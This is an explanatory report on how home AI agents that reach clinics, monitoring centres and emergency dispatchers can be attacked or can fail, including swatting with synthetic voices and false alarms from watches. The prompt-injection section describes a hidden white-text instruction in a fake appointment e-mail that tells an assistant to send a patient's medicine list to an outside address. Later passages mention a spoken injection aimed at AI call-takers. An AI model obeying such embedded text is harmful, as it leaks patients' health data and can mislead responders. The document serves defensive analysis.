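# Attack surfaces of home AI agents that connect to healthcare and emergency services

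## How a home agent reaches doctors and emergency services

A home agent is AI software that acts for a household. It reads messages and sensors, and it can call, write, book appointments or control devices. Much of its work involves shopping, bills and calendars, where a mistake usually costs money. Some home agents can also contact clinics, alarm companies, and ambulance and police dispatchers. These organisations have to decide whether a request is real, sometimes within seconds, and the requests often send private information out of the house.

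The example here is a hypothetical woman of 81 who lives alone. Her watch measures her heart rate and detects hard falls. Cameras cover the front door and the kitchen, and her daughter, who lives in another city, has a login for them. The home agent can use her phone line, which runs over the internet (VoIP). It can also read her medical records and sign in to her clinic's portal, the website where the clinic posts results, answers messages and offers appointments. Many people already have most of these things, but it is unusual for a single piece of software to be able to use all of them.

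A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can put data into it or get data out. Her system's attack surface includes the camera password, the phone number and the mailbox. It also includes the kitchen microphone, which picks up anyone nearby, and the calendar, if strangers can send invitations to it. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from one party's control to another's and the receiver must decide what to believe. The agent's report that she is lying on the floor crosses a trust boundary on its way to the ambulance service, and a message from the clinic crosses one when the agent reads it.

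### Calls to a dispatch centre

The oldest of a home agent's links to outside help is a voice call to a dispatch centre, which answers emergency calls and sends police, fire or ambulance crews. The call carries a voice, a phone number and some indication of location.

Calls to 911 in North America and 112 in the European Union are answered at many different centres, so the network has to work out which one covers the caller's location before anyone has spoken. For a traditional landline, the phone company keeps an address for every number. Equipment in the network looks up the number and picks the centre, and the dispatcher sees the number and address on a screen. For a mobile call, the network starts with the location of the mast that carries the call, or with the phone's own position where the network supports that, and a more exact estimate can follow. In much of Europe, a smartphone that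 dials 112 also works out its own location and sends it in a separate message. Internet lines are harder to locate because they work from anywhere with a connection, so the provider commonly falls back on whatever address the customer registered.

Google's emergency calling for the home shows why that address matters. According to Google's *Troubleshoot emergency calling*, a 911 call goes to a national call centre if Google has failed to verify the address, and may go there while the check is still running. Someone at the centre then has to find out where the emergency is and transfer the call. Google also allows customers to use the feature only for the registered address. If the woman fell at her daughter's flat, an agent that relied on a service like this could send the crew to an empty house.

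A dispatcher can ask questions, listen to the background, call the number back and compare the spoken address with the one on the screen. The dispatcher still has to trust that the caller is who they claim to be and that the emergency is real. This makes spoofing possible, which means impersonating another person, device, number or organisation. Phone companies in the United States now digitally sign many caller numbers, which makes a number harder to fake but does not show whether the caller is telling the truth.

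Now suppose the kitchen camera shows the woman on the floor, she does not respond when the agent speaks to her, and the agent calls 911 in a synthetic voice. It can immediately give her address, age, heart rate and medicines, but it will do badly with questions such as whether her skin is cold or her neck hurts. The dispatcher also has very little to help distinguish this call from a hoax that uses the same kind of voice.

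The watch can also call, but it gives the dispatcher less information. After a hard fall and a period without movement, a watch of this type dials the emergency number, plays a recorded message and gives its location. The dispatcher can try to speak to the wearer or call back. If nobody answers, the dispatcher has only the location and the watch's inference that someone is hurt, based on a jolt followed by stillness. A watch that has flown off a wrist can record much the same pattern.

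### Alarms through a company, and data alongside the call

Many home alarms go first to a monitoring centre, a private company that receives them and decides whether to pass them on to the dispatch centre. The signal can be as short as an account number and a code for the type of event. Everything else the operator knows comes from the customer's file, which lists the address, who has a key, a password for calling off a false alarm, and perhaps any illnesses the customer has.

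The operator can check more than a dispatcher can, with time to ring the house, ask for the password and call a relative. Some services also let the operator view a camera clip. But these checks depend on the customer's file and account. An intruder who controls the account may be able to set off the alarm, change the contact numbers and then answer when the operator rings to confirm. The handoff from the operator to the dispatch centre is another trust boundary. The dispatch centre cannot see the sensor and deals with the company every day, so it tends to trust a false alarm that the operator has passed on.

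Next Generation 911 (NG911), the move of North American emergency calling to internet technology, lets data travel with an emergency call. The older system gives the dispatcher a voice, a number, a subscriber's name and, where available, a location. An NG911 call crosses a managed internet network that emergency services share, and it can include text, photographs, video and readings from sensors or medical alarms. The network routes the call to the centre that serves the caller's current position, and one centre can transfer a call to another with all its attached data.

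This could be a real benefit to the woman on the kitchen floor. The agent could attach a camera still, the last hour of her heart rate and her list of medicines, and the crew could read them on the way. The dispatcher can compare the picture with what the caller says, but mostly has to trust that it shows this kitchen today and that nobody has altered it.

NG911 also enlarges the dispatch centre's own attack surface, since its computers now have to open files from strangers. The centre must record these files along with the voice call, so private images, such as a photograph of an old woman in her nightdress, end up in a public agency's archive.

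How soon this matters to her depends on where she lives. The United States began planning NG911 in 2000. Palm Beach County, Florida, had the first NG911 network in 2010, and Washington State completed the first statewide one in 2012. California scrapped its design in 2025 after spending about $450 million, and planned to start again.

### Records and the clinic

With medical records, most of the sensitive data flows to the agent. Once the woman has logged in and consented, the clinic's system issues an access token, a digital key that lets software fetch specified data until it expires or someone revokes it. The agent presents the token and receives records of diagnoses, medicines and test results. The clinic's system can check that the token is valid and which data it covers, but it relies on the person who logged in being the patient and on the software holding the token using the data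 as she would want.

The agent also has to rely on the records it receives, which are sometimes wrong. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced a feature connecting the chatbot to medical records, warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date. Its example is a medicine that remains on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. If the agent passes that list to an ambulance crew, it passes on the error too.

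The last connection is for messages and bookings. The agent signs in to the portal as the patient, or phones the front desk, and asks for an appointment, a repeat prescription or an answer about a test. A receptionist, a nurse or the clinic's own software receives the request. Staff can ask a caller for a date of birth. When a message arrives through the portal, they can see that it came from the patient's account and will assume that it expresses the patient's wishes.

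Prompt injection exploits this assumption. An attacker places text or sound where an AI model will process it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, the woman might receive an e-mail that looks like an appointment reminder. Under the date, a sentence in white letters on a white background instructs any assistant processing the message to send a list of her current medicines to a certain address for "pre-registration". She never sees the sentence, but the agent processes it. Because the e-mail and her own requests both reach the model as text, the model can't tell with certainty which instructions are hers. Researchers have made such attacks work against commercial assistants.

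A clinic can use better identity checks to catch a spoofer who pretends to be the patient, but these checks don't catch a successful prompt injection. The attacker's request then comes from the patient's own agent, using her account and login, so it passes every identity check.

### What can go wrong

An attack on these links, or a failure in them, can cause three harms: someone believes a false request, a real request is ignored or never arrives, or private data reaches the wrong party.

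A convincing false request to emergency services can send armed police to a resident's home or divert an ambulance from someone who needs it. A false request to a clinic can cancel a scan or send a prescription to a different pharmacy, and the change may go unnoticed for weeks.

Genuine requests can fail even without an attacker. A dispatcher may mistake the agent's synthetic voice for a hoax and hang up. A portal's defences against automated logins may lock the agent out. After five false alarms in a month, a monitoring centre may call the house and wait a little longer than it used to. An attacker can deliberately cause the same failures by tying up the phone line or setting off so many alarms that people start ignoring them. This harm probably leaves the least evidence of the three, because no crew goes out and nobody writes a report.

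A home agent can leak private data during a call that otherwise goes well. An ambulance crew needs to know which medicines the patient takes and perhaps the code for the front door, but not her psychiatric history, which is in the same records. A leak can also make later fraud easier, since a caller who knows the name of her cardiologist and the date of her last visit sounds very much like the clinic.

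Reducing one of these three risks can increase another. A dispatch centre that insisted on ringing back before it sent anyone would stop some hoaxes but delay help by minutes for a person having a stroke. Photographs and heart readings make a true call more believable, but they also send more private data outside the house. The usual safeguard for AI agents is to ask the owner before any risky step. This works well for a prescription but fails when the owner is unconscious, which is when the agent's call matters most. She could give permission in advance, but then the agent would have standing authority to call for help and disclose her data, and an attacker who can mislead the agent could use that authority.

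### What current products offer

As of December 2026 the woman could buy most of these links, though hardly from one company.

Google includes emergency calling in Google Home Premium, the smart-home subscription that replaced Nest Aware. A person starts the voice call from the Home app on a phone, so the dispatcher can question them. According to a Google help page from the Nest Aware period, the 911 centre also sees the caller's number, so the dispatcher can call them back.

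Google's AI features for the same devices are called Gemini for Home. A household has to opt in. After that, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, everyone in the home can use them on every eligible device, including devices added later. For a woman who lives alone, "everyone" would presumably mean carers and visitors. A health-related request can involve no contact with a provider. For example, Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* includes a sample request to add a dentist appointment to the calendar, which adds an entry to her own calendar without notifying the dentist's office.

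OpenAI lets users connect ChatGPT to their medical records. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* named b.well, which runs a health data network, as its partner for reaching American healthcare providers. The feature went to a limited group at first and began rolling out to adult users across the United States in July. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can fetch records from supported hospital systems but cannot change anything the provider holds. ChatGPT also keeps its own profile of the user's conditions, medicines and family history. The user can change this profile in conversation, so its list of medicines may come to differ from the clinic's. An attacker who got a false entry into the profile could mislead anyone who relied on the agent, without changing the clinic's record. This attack is inferred from the design and is not based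 on a reported case.

On the same page, OpenAI says the connection is intended for the user's own records, so the daughter is not supposed to attach her mother's records to her own account. The default permission, "Allow low-risk actions", is the third of four settings that run from always asking to allowing everything. Before ChatGPT does something in another connected app that could disclose health information, additional safeguards check that the sharing matches what the user asked for. ChatGPT may also ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions. OpenAI tells users with urgent symptoms to seek immediate professional help.

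OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are the closest thing to the agent in the example. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of OpenAI's September launch announcement, describes an agent that is always running, has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that the owner chooses what it may do by itself. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), also from OpenAI, explains that owners can write custom rules and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. On December 2, the company extended dots to its $20-a-month plan. It is now also rolling out Health inside dots for Americans who have access to both, so an agent that can write to other people can also access medical records.

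It is less clear whether a dot will deal with a clinic. The everyday tasks in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, such as catching a rise in an internet bill, claiming a price-match refund on a television and watching for apartments, don't involve doctors or emergencies. But Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that dots can now sign in to websites with passwords from ChatGPT's own password manager or from 1Password. If the woman saved her patient portal password there, a dot could in principle read her messages and book appointments for her, provided that the portal didn't block it. OpenAI had already described a similar use in July 2025, when its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* said that users could have that earlier product "find specialists and schedule appointments", though the company now marks the post as outdated.

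Watches and phones dial emergency numbers after a fall or a crash, but they follow a fixed procedure and do not hold a conversation. A general-purpose agent that decides by itself to call a dispatch centre, answers the dispatcher's questions and sends a picture from the kitchen is not yet an ordinary consumer product, and many dispatch centres could not receive the picture. In practice, the woman would have a watch from one company, an alarm contract with another, and an assistant that reads her records and mail. Her phone number, e-mail address and a few passwords connect these services, and an attacker who obtains them can reach several of the services without touching the AI.

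## Hoax emergency calls made with synthetic voices

An attacker who has someone's address but none of their passwords can still send armed police to their door. In swatting, a hoaxer tells the emergency services that lives are in immediate danger at a particular place, usually from a gunman, a bomb or a hostage-taker. Police then arrive in force and confront people who don't know what is happening. The word comes from SWAT, the American name for police tactical teams. The FBI, which updated its public warning about swatting in August 2026, says it can lead to injuries and deaths.

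On August 21, 2025, a hoax of this kind interrupted a mass for new students at Villanova University in Pennsylvania. Police swarmed the campus within minutes and found no gunman, Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga had similar reports the same day, and police found no threat there either.

Hoaxers were using synthetic voices at least two years before that. In 2023 Vice described an operator known as Torswats who sold hoax calls online. Torswats charged $75 to close a school and $50 for a raid in which police would handcuff the victim and search the house, with discounts for returning customers. A synthetic voice let Torswats make many threats with little effort and kept the operator's own voice off the recordings. According to *Incident 524* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, some of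 the calls led to lockdowns, searches or armed police responses. Nobody identified the software that produced the voices.

### What dispatch centres reported in 2026

The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) provides some of the few broad figures on these calls. The alliance is an information-sharing group run by Motorola Solutions, which sells dispatch equipment. The alliance and APCO, the professional association for dispatch centre workers, ran a survey from December 4, 2025 to January 30, 2026, and 766 people responded.

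Of these, 641 reported at least one swatting incident in the previous year. Among them, 473 reported one to five incidents, 100 reported six to ten, and 68 reported more than ten. Another 65 reported none. The remaining 60 could not give a number, partly because their older logging systems don't track such calls.

The finding that 84% of respondents had dealt with swatting can't be extended to all dispatch centres. APCO's members and contacts chose whether to answer, and people whose centres had been through a hoax had more reason to do so. The Public Safety Threat Alliance also uses respondents and centres interchangeably in its counts, though two people from one centre could presumably both have replied. It acknowledges the possible bias but argues that the true number of incidents is probably higher, because some centres cannot count them and others log them as "false alarm" or "misuse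 of emergency lines". Such undercounting is plausible at the centres that answered, but it is little evidence about the ones that didn't.

In the survey, caller ID spoofing was the most common answer for what makes a hoax hard to recognise, with 549 respondents. VoIP services came next with 466, and 262 reported AI-generated voices.

The last figure is the weakest of the three. Call-takers recognised these voices by a robotic tone, a flat rhythm or odd phrasing, so the 262 reports are judgements made by ear during a stressful call. They would have missed a good imitation of a human voice, and they could have wrongly reported a frightened person reading from notes or someone who speaks through a text-to-speech device. The figure does show that many call-takers now believe they have heard a machine on the line, which will affect how they treat the next voice that sounds like one.

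Private homes were the most frequent targets in the survey, while the FBI describes a shift from private individuals towards schools, hospitals, government buildings and other public places. Both can be true, since hoaxes against institutions can increase while homes remain the largest group. The woman's risk of being swatted is probably small, as many hoaxes against homes grow out of gaming disputes, personal grudges or extortion. The problem for her agent is that it will be calling people who have learned to expect hoaxes.

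### What a call-taker can check in the first minute

Call-takers work under what the Public Safety Threat Alliance calls a "no-fail" mandate. They must treat every report as true until they have definite proof that it is false. The first minute of a call rarely provides that proof, but it can provide some evidence, and how much depends on what the caller claims has happened.

Local knowledge helps dispatchers recognise hoax calls about schools. Reporting on a wave of school hoaxes, the Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2023) described a call in Burley about a classroom and a teacher that did not exist. A similar mistake in a call about Hastings High School in Nebraska immediately made dispatchers suspicious. Dispatchers have fewer chances to catch a hoax about a private house this way, because nobody at the dispatch centre knows what the rooms look like or who visits.

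The number of callers can also help identify a hoax. A shooting in a crowded school should produce many calls, so a single call is odd. This check doesn't help with a reported fall in the kitchen of a woman who lives alone, because a real fall there would produce one call at most.

Calling back works well against a spoofed number. If a hoaxer makes a call appear to come from a resident's phone, the return call reaches the resident, who can say she is unhurt. If her agent made the original call, it will probably answer the return call too and repeat what it said before. That confirms the number is real, but it doesn't expose the hoax if a prompt injection has fooled the agent.

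Jeremy DeMar of Intrado, a 911 technology supplier, writes in Contact Center Pipeline's *9-1-1 at Risk* that web-based tools have made it easier to check a caller's location and other details. A location that matches the caller's account is weaker evidence when the call comes over an internet line, because the call-taker may see only the line's registered address. A call-taker who still has doubts can alert a supervisor.

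### What a signed number proves

The digital signatures that phone companies add to caller numbers follow a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. American regulators have required large companies to use the standards since June 30, 2021, and extended the requirement to smaller ones over the next two years. Canada introduced a similar rule in November 2021.

Suppose the woman's agent makes a call over her internet line. Her phone company checks whether the number shown on the call is one it has assigned to her. It then creates a short digital message containing her number, the number she is calling and a grade for how much the company knows about the caller. The company signs this message with a secret key and sends it with the call. The receiving phone company checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered the message or signed it without the right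 key.

There are three grades:

- **A** means that the phone company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use this number.
- **B** means that it knows the customer but cannot confirm the number.
- **C** means that it knows only where the call entered its network, for example through a gateway from another company.

The woman's call should get an A, but the signature may never reach the dispatch centre, because it travels with internet-based calls and older parts of the phone network cannot carry it. A missing signature therefore proves very little, and a dispatch centre could hardly refuse an emergency call for lack of one. Coverage also varies by country. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, decided in February 2024 not to adopt the system for the time being. These gaps may help explain why so many respondents still named spoofing as an obstacle years after the American deadline.

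Even an A shows only that the call came from a customer entitled to the number. The speaker could be the woman, a visitor using her phone, or an intruder who has taken over her phone account. A hoaxer with a properly registered number can also get an A. The signature also doesn't show whether anyone is hurt.

An AI scam led a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, to call 911, according to Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025). She had received a call that appeared to come from her mother's number. The caller said that her mother was being threatened with a gun, and the woman heard a voice in the background that sounded like her mother's. After she called 911, officers tracked the mother's phone to her workplace, saw it start to move, and pulled over a car.

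The daughter was a real person making an honest report, so checking her identity or number would have revealed nothing wrong. She had been deceived in the previous call. A home agent could make the same mistake if it answered a call from someone imitating a relative and then reported the supposed emergency. Like people, software can't easily tell whether a familiar voice is genuine, and an agent may act faster than a person who first phones her mother's office.

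A newer extension of the signing system adds the caller's name, a logo and a reason for the call to the signed message. This could help honest agents, because a phone company could in principle use it to label a call as coming from an automated assistant at a registered address. The dispatcher would then know that the caller was an automated assistant, which a voice alone can't prove, but would still have to decide whether its report was correct.

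### The FBI's warning signs and an honest agent

The FBI's August 2026 notice lists the typical features of a swatting call. It is written for the public, including people at schools and workplaces who may receive a hoax call, but the features also matter to dispatchers. The comparison below uses a hypothetical case in which the woman has fallen and is not responding, and her agent is calling for an ambulance.

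| Warning sign | A genuine call from the woman's agent |
|---|---|
| The call comes from an internet number, which may appear as all zeros or nines, or as blocked | Her line runs over the internet, though her real number should appear |
| The call arrives on a non-emergency line | Possible, if the agent's phone service cannot reach her local 911 centre |
| Nobody else reports the emergency | Almost certain, because she lives alone |
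| The call comes from outside the United States | Unlikely if the agent uses her own phone line |
| Details are vague, or answers change | The agent knows her address and medicines but may be vague about her condition |
| The caller mispronounces local names | Quite likely for a synthetic voice and an unusual street name |
| The caller sounds calm or seems to be reading a script | Almost certain |

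Three of the seven signs would appear in nearly every such call, and three more could easily appear. The least obvious of these may be the use of a non-emergency line. An agent that runs in a distant data centre and uses a general internet phone service may be unable to dial 911, or may reach a centre in the wrong place. It would then have to look up the ordinary number of the woman's local police or ambulance service. Her daughter would have the same problem, because dialling 911 from another city connects her to that city's dispatchers.

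The FBI sensibly tells readers to consider the signs in context and not one at a time, but counting the signs can also mislead. In a human caller, four signs are separate oddities that together justify more suspicion than any one of them. In an agent's call, the internet number, the level tone and the mispronounced street can all result from software making the call. Once the dispatcher knows that software is calling, the other signs add very little. A dispatcher who treated each one as new evidence would become nearly certain that a genuine call was a hoax.

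Calmness is a particularly poor sign of a hoax. Vice's account of Torswats opens with a February 2023 call in which a panicked-sounding man says he has put explosives in a school, so hoaxers could already synthesize a frightened voice then. An honest agent is more likely than a hoaxer to sound calm, unless its developers make it fake distress, which would make it less honest and probably harder to understand.

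### How much a synthetic voice reveals

This example uses invented numbers to show how the link between synthetic voices and hoaxes changes as home agents become common. Suppose that 2% of calls to a dispatch centre are hoaxes, and that the call-taker hears a synthetic voice in 40% of hoaxes but in only 0.1% of real calls, such as those from people who use speech devices.

Out of 10,000 calls, 200 are hoaxes, and 80 of these have a synthetic voice. The other 9,800 calls are real, and about 10 of these have a synthetic voice. The call-taker therefore hears about 90 synthetic voices, of which 80 belong to hoaxers. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the same answer:

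(0.02 × 0.40) ÷ (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.89

At this centre, a call made with a synthetic voice has an 89% chance of being a hoax. A call-taker would have good reason to suspect all such calls, but would be wrong about the 10 genuine callers who use synthetic voices.

Now suppose that home agents come to place 5% of real calls, while the hoaxers carry on as before. The number of real calls with a synthetic voice rises from about 10 to 490. The hoaxers' 80 calls are now part of a group of 570:

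(0.02 × 0.40) ÷ (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

The chance that a call with a synthetic voice is a hoax has fallen to 14%. It would already be 50% if only about 0.8% of real calls had a synthetic voice, so a fairly small number of agents would be enough to make the voice weaker evidence of a hoax.

Dispatchers may not believe the first households that use AI agents to call emergency services, because nearly all the synthetic voices dispatchers have heard came from hoaxers. Once such agents are common, a synthetic voice will no longer help dispatchers identify a hoax, because thousands of legitimate agents will sound the same. Training is likely to lag behind this change, so a call-taker who learned in 2026 that a synthetic voice signals a hoax may still believe it in 2029.

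The results depend heavily on the assumed 2%, which is probably much too high for swatting as a share of all calls. American 911 centres handle hundreds of millions of calls a year, according to Contact Center Pipeline, while most respondents in the alliance's survey had between one and five swatting incidents. If only 0.1% of calls were hoaxes and the other assumptions stayed the same, a call in a synthetic voice would have a 29% chance of being a hoax before agents arrived and less than a 1% chance afterwards. Hanging up on synthetic voices would then be a bad mistake even today. The survey doesn't show the true share, because it counted incidents per year and not the percentage of calls that were hoaxes.

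The type of emergency also affects how likely a synthetic voice is to be a hoax. Swatters mostly report shootings, bombs and hostages, while a home agent will mostly report falls, chest pain and smoke. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 calls about a shooting are hoaxes, and 40 of those hoaxes use a synthetic voice. If agents place 1% of the 900 real calls, they add only 9 synthetic voices, so a synthetic-voice call still has an 82% chance of being a hoax. A dispatcher could reasonably believe a synthetic-voice call about an old woman on the floor but doubt one about a gunman. However, an agent that hears a real break-in will then have a harder time getting help.

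### When software answers the phone

Some dispatch centres now also use AI to answer calls. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described several examples in March 2025. Charleston County, South Carolina, has an AI call-taker named Matthew that handles administrative lines and an online portal. Jefferson County, Colorado, has used AI since December 2022, and its AI assistant processes up to 40% of calls for service on administrative lines. These systems give human call-takers more time for urgent calls, which is a considerable benefit at short-staffed centres.

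Hoaxers also use non-emergency lines, though. According to the FBI, a hoaxer who calls a non-emergency number may be using an internet phone service that cannot dial 911 directly. A police lieutenant told WUWM that one of the 2023 school hoaxes came in this way. At a centre with an AI call-taker, software could therefore be the first to answer a call about an invented shooting, or about the woman's fall if her agent has to use the non-emergency number.

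None of these examples involves an AI call-taker that mishandled such a call, so the risks here are inferred from how the systems work. The most serious risk is that the software treats a real emergency as routine and delays the transfer to a person. If the software sends a human dispatcher only a written summary, a hoax may seem more credible than it would over the phone, because text does not preserve the pauses, background noise or flat tone that might have made the dispatcher suspicious. If the software uses a language model, a caller might also try a spoken prompt injection, such as saying that a supervisor has already verified the report.

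When the woman's agent calls an AI call-taker, two pieces of software must both determine that she needs help. They may do this very quickly, since the agent can give her address and medicines in whatever order the call-taker requests them. But their only evidence of whether she is breathing normally comes from her camera and watch, and the call may end before any person has judged whether that evidence makes sense. It would be sensible for the call-taking software to transfer every report of a medical emergency to a human immediately, whether the caller is a person or an AI agent.

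The European Union's AI Act covers part of this. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, and those systems must meet requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping, cybersecurity and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe the relevant category, which includes AI intended to evaluate and classify "emergency calls by natural persons", dispatch police, firefighters or medical crews, or decide which calls get help first. It also includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

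These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the amendment came into force on July 27 and moved the date for this group of systems to December 2, 2027. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same date. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, adds that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any event. Many dispatch centres are public bodies, so some systems already in use may have until then.

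The first part of the rule refers to "natural persons", meaning human beings. A home agent is not one, although it calls on behalf of one, so software that only classified calls from agents might seem to fall outside that part. The parts about dispatching crews and setting priorities have no such limit, so they would cover software that decided how quickly an ambulance went to the woman, whoever had made the call. An AI call-taker that dealt only with noise complaints would probably not be covered, but one that listened for emergencies and passed them on probably would be, because it would be classifying calls.

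The rule applies to software on the receiving side, and it does not clearly cover the woman's own agent when that agent decides whether her fall is serious enough to report.

### Checking first or sending first

The case for better checks is that police who believe a hoax can arrive at a quiet house expecting a violent crime, and the resident, who isn't expecting them, may react in a way that alarms the officers. The Public Safety Threat Alliance argues that the call-taker's assessment in the opening seconds can determine whether officers arrive with weapons drawn or approach with caution. It recommends written procedures, training based on realistic scenarios and contacts who can quickly confirm what is happening at a site. Many of the centres in its survey had no written procedure for swatting, and 445 respondents supported a national database, since a hoaxer can currently use one number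 against several neighbouring counties before anyone notices the connection.

The argument against verifying a call before sending help is that people can die during the delay. In Contact Center Pipeline, DeMar defends the emergency services' saying "when in doubt, send them out", meaning that responders should go if a call might be real. DeMar also wants better training and verification tools, but says that decisions cannot stall while call-takers use them, and that AI should not decide by itself whether a call is genuine. DeMar's employer and the company behind the alliance both sell technology to dispatch centres, so they have a commercial reason to support new tools. That interest is less likely to explain the argument for sending help first, which applies even to centres that buy nothing.

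The argument is very strong for ambulances. In the most suspicious result in the example above, a synthetic voice means an 89% chance of a hoax, which leaves an 11% chance that someone needs help. Sending an ambulance is the better choice if ignoring a real emergency would do more than about eight times as much harm as a wasted trip. Ignoring a real stroke would usually do far more harm than that. The calculation could change if another patient is waiting for the only ambulance in the area.

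Armed police are different because a false call can lead them to injure people at the address. DeMar recommends sending responders and telling them about any doubts, so that they know to be careful when they arrive. The call-taker can keep checking the report while they drive. In most cases this seems better than sending officers without a warning or holding them at the station until someone has confirmed the report, but it works only if the officers hear about the doubts and change their approach because of them.

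A home agent could make a genuine emergency call easier to verify. It could say that it is an automated assistant, then give the resident's address, what its sensors have detected and the phone number of a neighbour who has a key. The dispatcher could send an ambulance and ring the neighbour while it was on its way. A hoaxer could copy the opening statement and supply an accomplice's number, so the neighbour's details would be much more useful if the dispatch centre already had them on file.

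The woman and her daughter can prepare for a hoax call that sends police to their house. The FBI's *Threat Actors Use 'Swatting' to Target Victims Nationwide* (2025) advises families to discuss swatting and plan what to do if police arrive. It also recommends strong, unique passwords and a second login step for smart-home devices, which hoaxers have sometimes hijacked to watch the police response. Her plan should also cover whether the agent may unlock the door for officers and what it should tell a dispatcher who calls to ask if she is safe.

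## Watches, phones and assistants that raise the alarm by themselves

Watches and phones can call emergency services without any action by their owner, and their software sometimes mistakes a fall on a ski slope for a car crash. These accidental calls can far outnumber swatting calls. In 2023, one Minnesota county was receiving hundreds of accidental calls a day.

A home agent that called for help would depend on similar sensors, and it would also have to judge how serious the situation was.

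### From the sensor to the dispatcher

Google's Pixel Watch 3 can call the emergency services when the wearer's pulse disappears. The watch shines green light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which varies with each heartbeat. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes three checks that the readings must pass. First, the pulse signal has to drop suddenly while the arm is still. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the pulse has gone. Finally, the watch switches on extra lights and sensors to look for a weak pulse the first sensor could have missed. Google designed this sequence to take less than a minute.

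The watch then vibrates and shows an "I'm OK" button. If the wearer doesn't respond, it tries again with a sound. The wearer can stop the process by pressing the button or deliberately moving the arm. After 35 seconds without a response, the watch tries to place the call. Its message tells the dispatcher that a wearable device has detected a possible loss of pulse, that the wearer is not responding, and where the wearer is.

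Crash Detection on iPhones and Apple Watches works in a similar way. According to Apple, the device sounds an alarm for 10 seconds and then begins a 30-second countdown with louder noises and stronger vibrations. If the owner hasn't responded by the end, the device calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message saying it has detected a severe crash. The message gives estimated coordinates and a search radius. It repeats every five seconds, more quietly after the first time so the owner or someone nearby can talk to the dispatcher.

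Google's watch feature is opt-in, according to the company's *Loss of Pulse Detection*, while Apple turns Crash Detection on by default. Apple's emergency call also shares the device's location even if the owner has disabled location services.

### How often the devices are wrong

In two studies, hundreds of people wore Google's watch during their everyday lives. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* reports one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 years of use. At that rate, a million watches would place about 46,000 unnecessary calls a year, or 126 a day. American dispatch centres receive an estimated 240 million calls a year (Goebel, Dameff and Tully, *Hacking 9-1-1*, 2019), so the watches would add about one call for every 5,000 the centres already receive.

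The estimate is imprecise because it is based on a single call. By the usual statistics for rare events, the true rate could be as high as one call every four years or as low as one in several centuries.

The check-in that the watch shows before calling prevents many mistaken calls. In one of Google's studies, it appeared 16 times, and responsive wearers cancelled it 15 times.

The feature also misses emergencies. It detected 67% of cases in a test that simulated cardiac arrest by cutting off blood flow to the arm. Real arrests are hard to study because they are rare and unpredictable. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* (van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of such algorithms have relied largely on simulated or artificially induced arrests. Google says the feature isn't intended for people with existing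 heart conditions. That may exclude the 81-year-old woman in the example, who sees a cardiologist.

The possible benefit is large. Shah and Sunshine cite figures from the Seattle area, where 20% of people survive a cardiac arrest that somebody witnesses, compared with 4% when nobody does. A watch can't close the whole gap, because it can only call for help, while a witness can start chest compressions. But it can sometimes alert someone close enough to help. *Wearable saving lives* (Jansen, Jaspers Focks and colleagues, 2026) describes a 69-year-old man whose heart stopped while he was running alone. His Apple Watch detected the fall and alerted the emergency services and his family, who reached him quickly and began resuscitation. The same alert would help the woman less, because her daughter lives in another city.

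Falls are harder to recognize than a missing pulse because people also stumble, drop into chairs and knock their wrists on things. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* tested a prototype on 23 people with a high risk of falling. It detected 27 of their 37 falls and raised a false alarm every 46 days, or five false alarms for every three falls detected. That false alarm rate is about 170 times the rate of unnecessary calls in Google's pulse studies, although the prototype is older and current watches may do better.

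People set off false alarms too. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* followed 216 users of emergency devices in the Czech Republic. They set off 4,409 alarms, nearly all by pressing a button, and 55% were accidental. Only 17% required the monitoring centre to intervene. The centre also handled the rest, which might otherwise have reached a public emergency line.

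Crash detection got its worst publicity in the 2022–23 ski season. Digital Trends reported 134 false calls in about five weeks at a resort area in Nagano, Japan, mainly from iPhones, and another 135 in Gifu in January. Dispatchers at one Colorado centre received 71 automated crash notifications in a single weekend, all of them false alarms. Many false alarms can therefore reach one small centre within a short time, but the error rate per device is unknown because nobody counted how many skiers were carrying one.

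Apple changed the software in late 2022 to reduce false calls, and said the feature had saved several lives, according to MacRumors (2023). The Gifu calls came after that update, although some owners may not have installed it yet. In the same report, a Colorado official warned that the volume of calls could desensitize dispatchers.

### A real crash that sounded like a false alarm

On May 18, 2023, a 19-year-old driver hit a tree on a country road in Hampshire, England. At 22:26 his iPhone called the police, reported that he had been in a serious crash and was not responding, and gave an accurate location. *George Dillion* (Charles, 2024), the coroner's report on his death, describes the control room's response.

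The operator logged "no direct request made" and noted no sounds of distress. Someone called the phone back and reached voicemail. A supervisor then asked an intelligence team to identify the phone's owner, but by 22:43 the team had found nothing. At 22:45 a member of the public called about the crash. At 22:59 the police sent the driver's phone a message asking whether there was an emergency.

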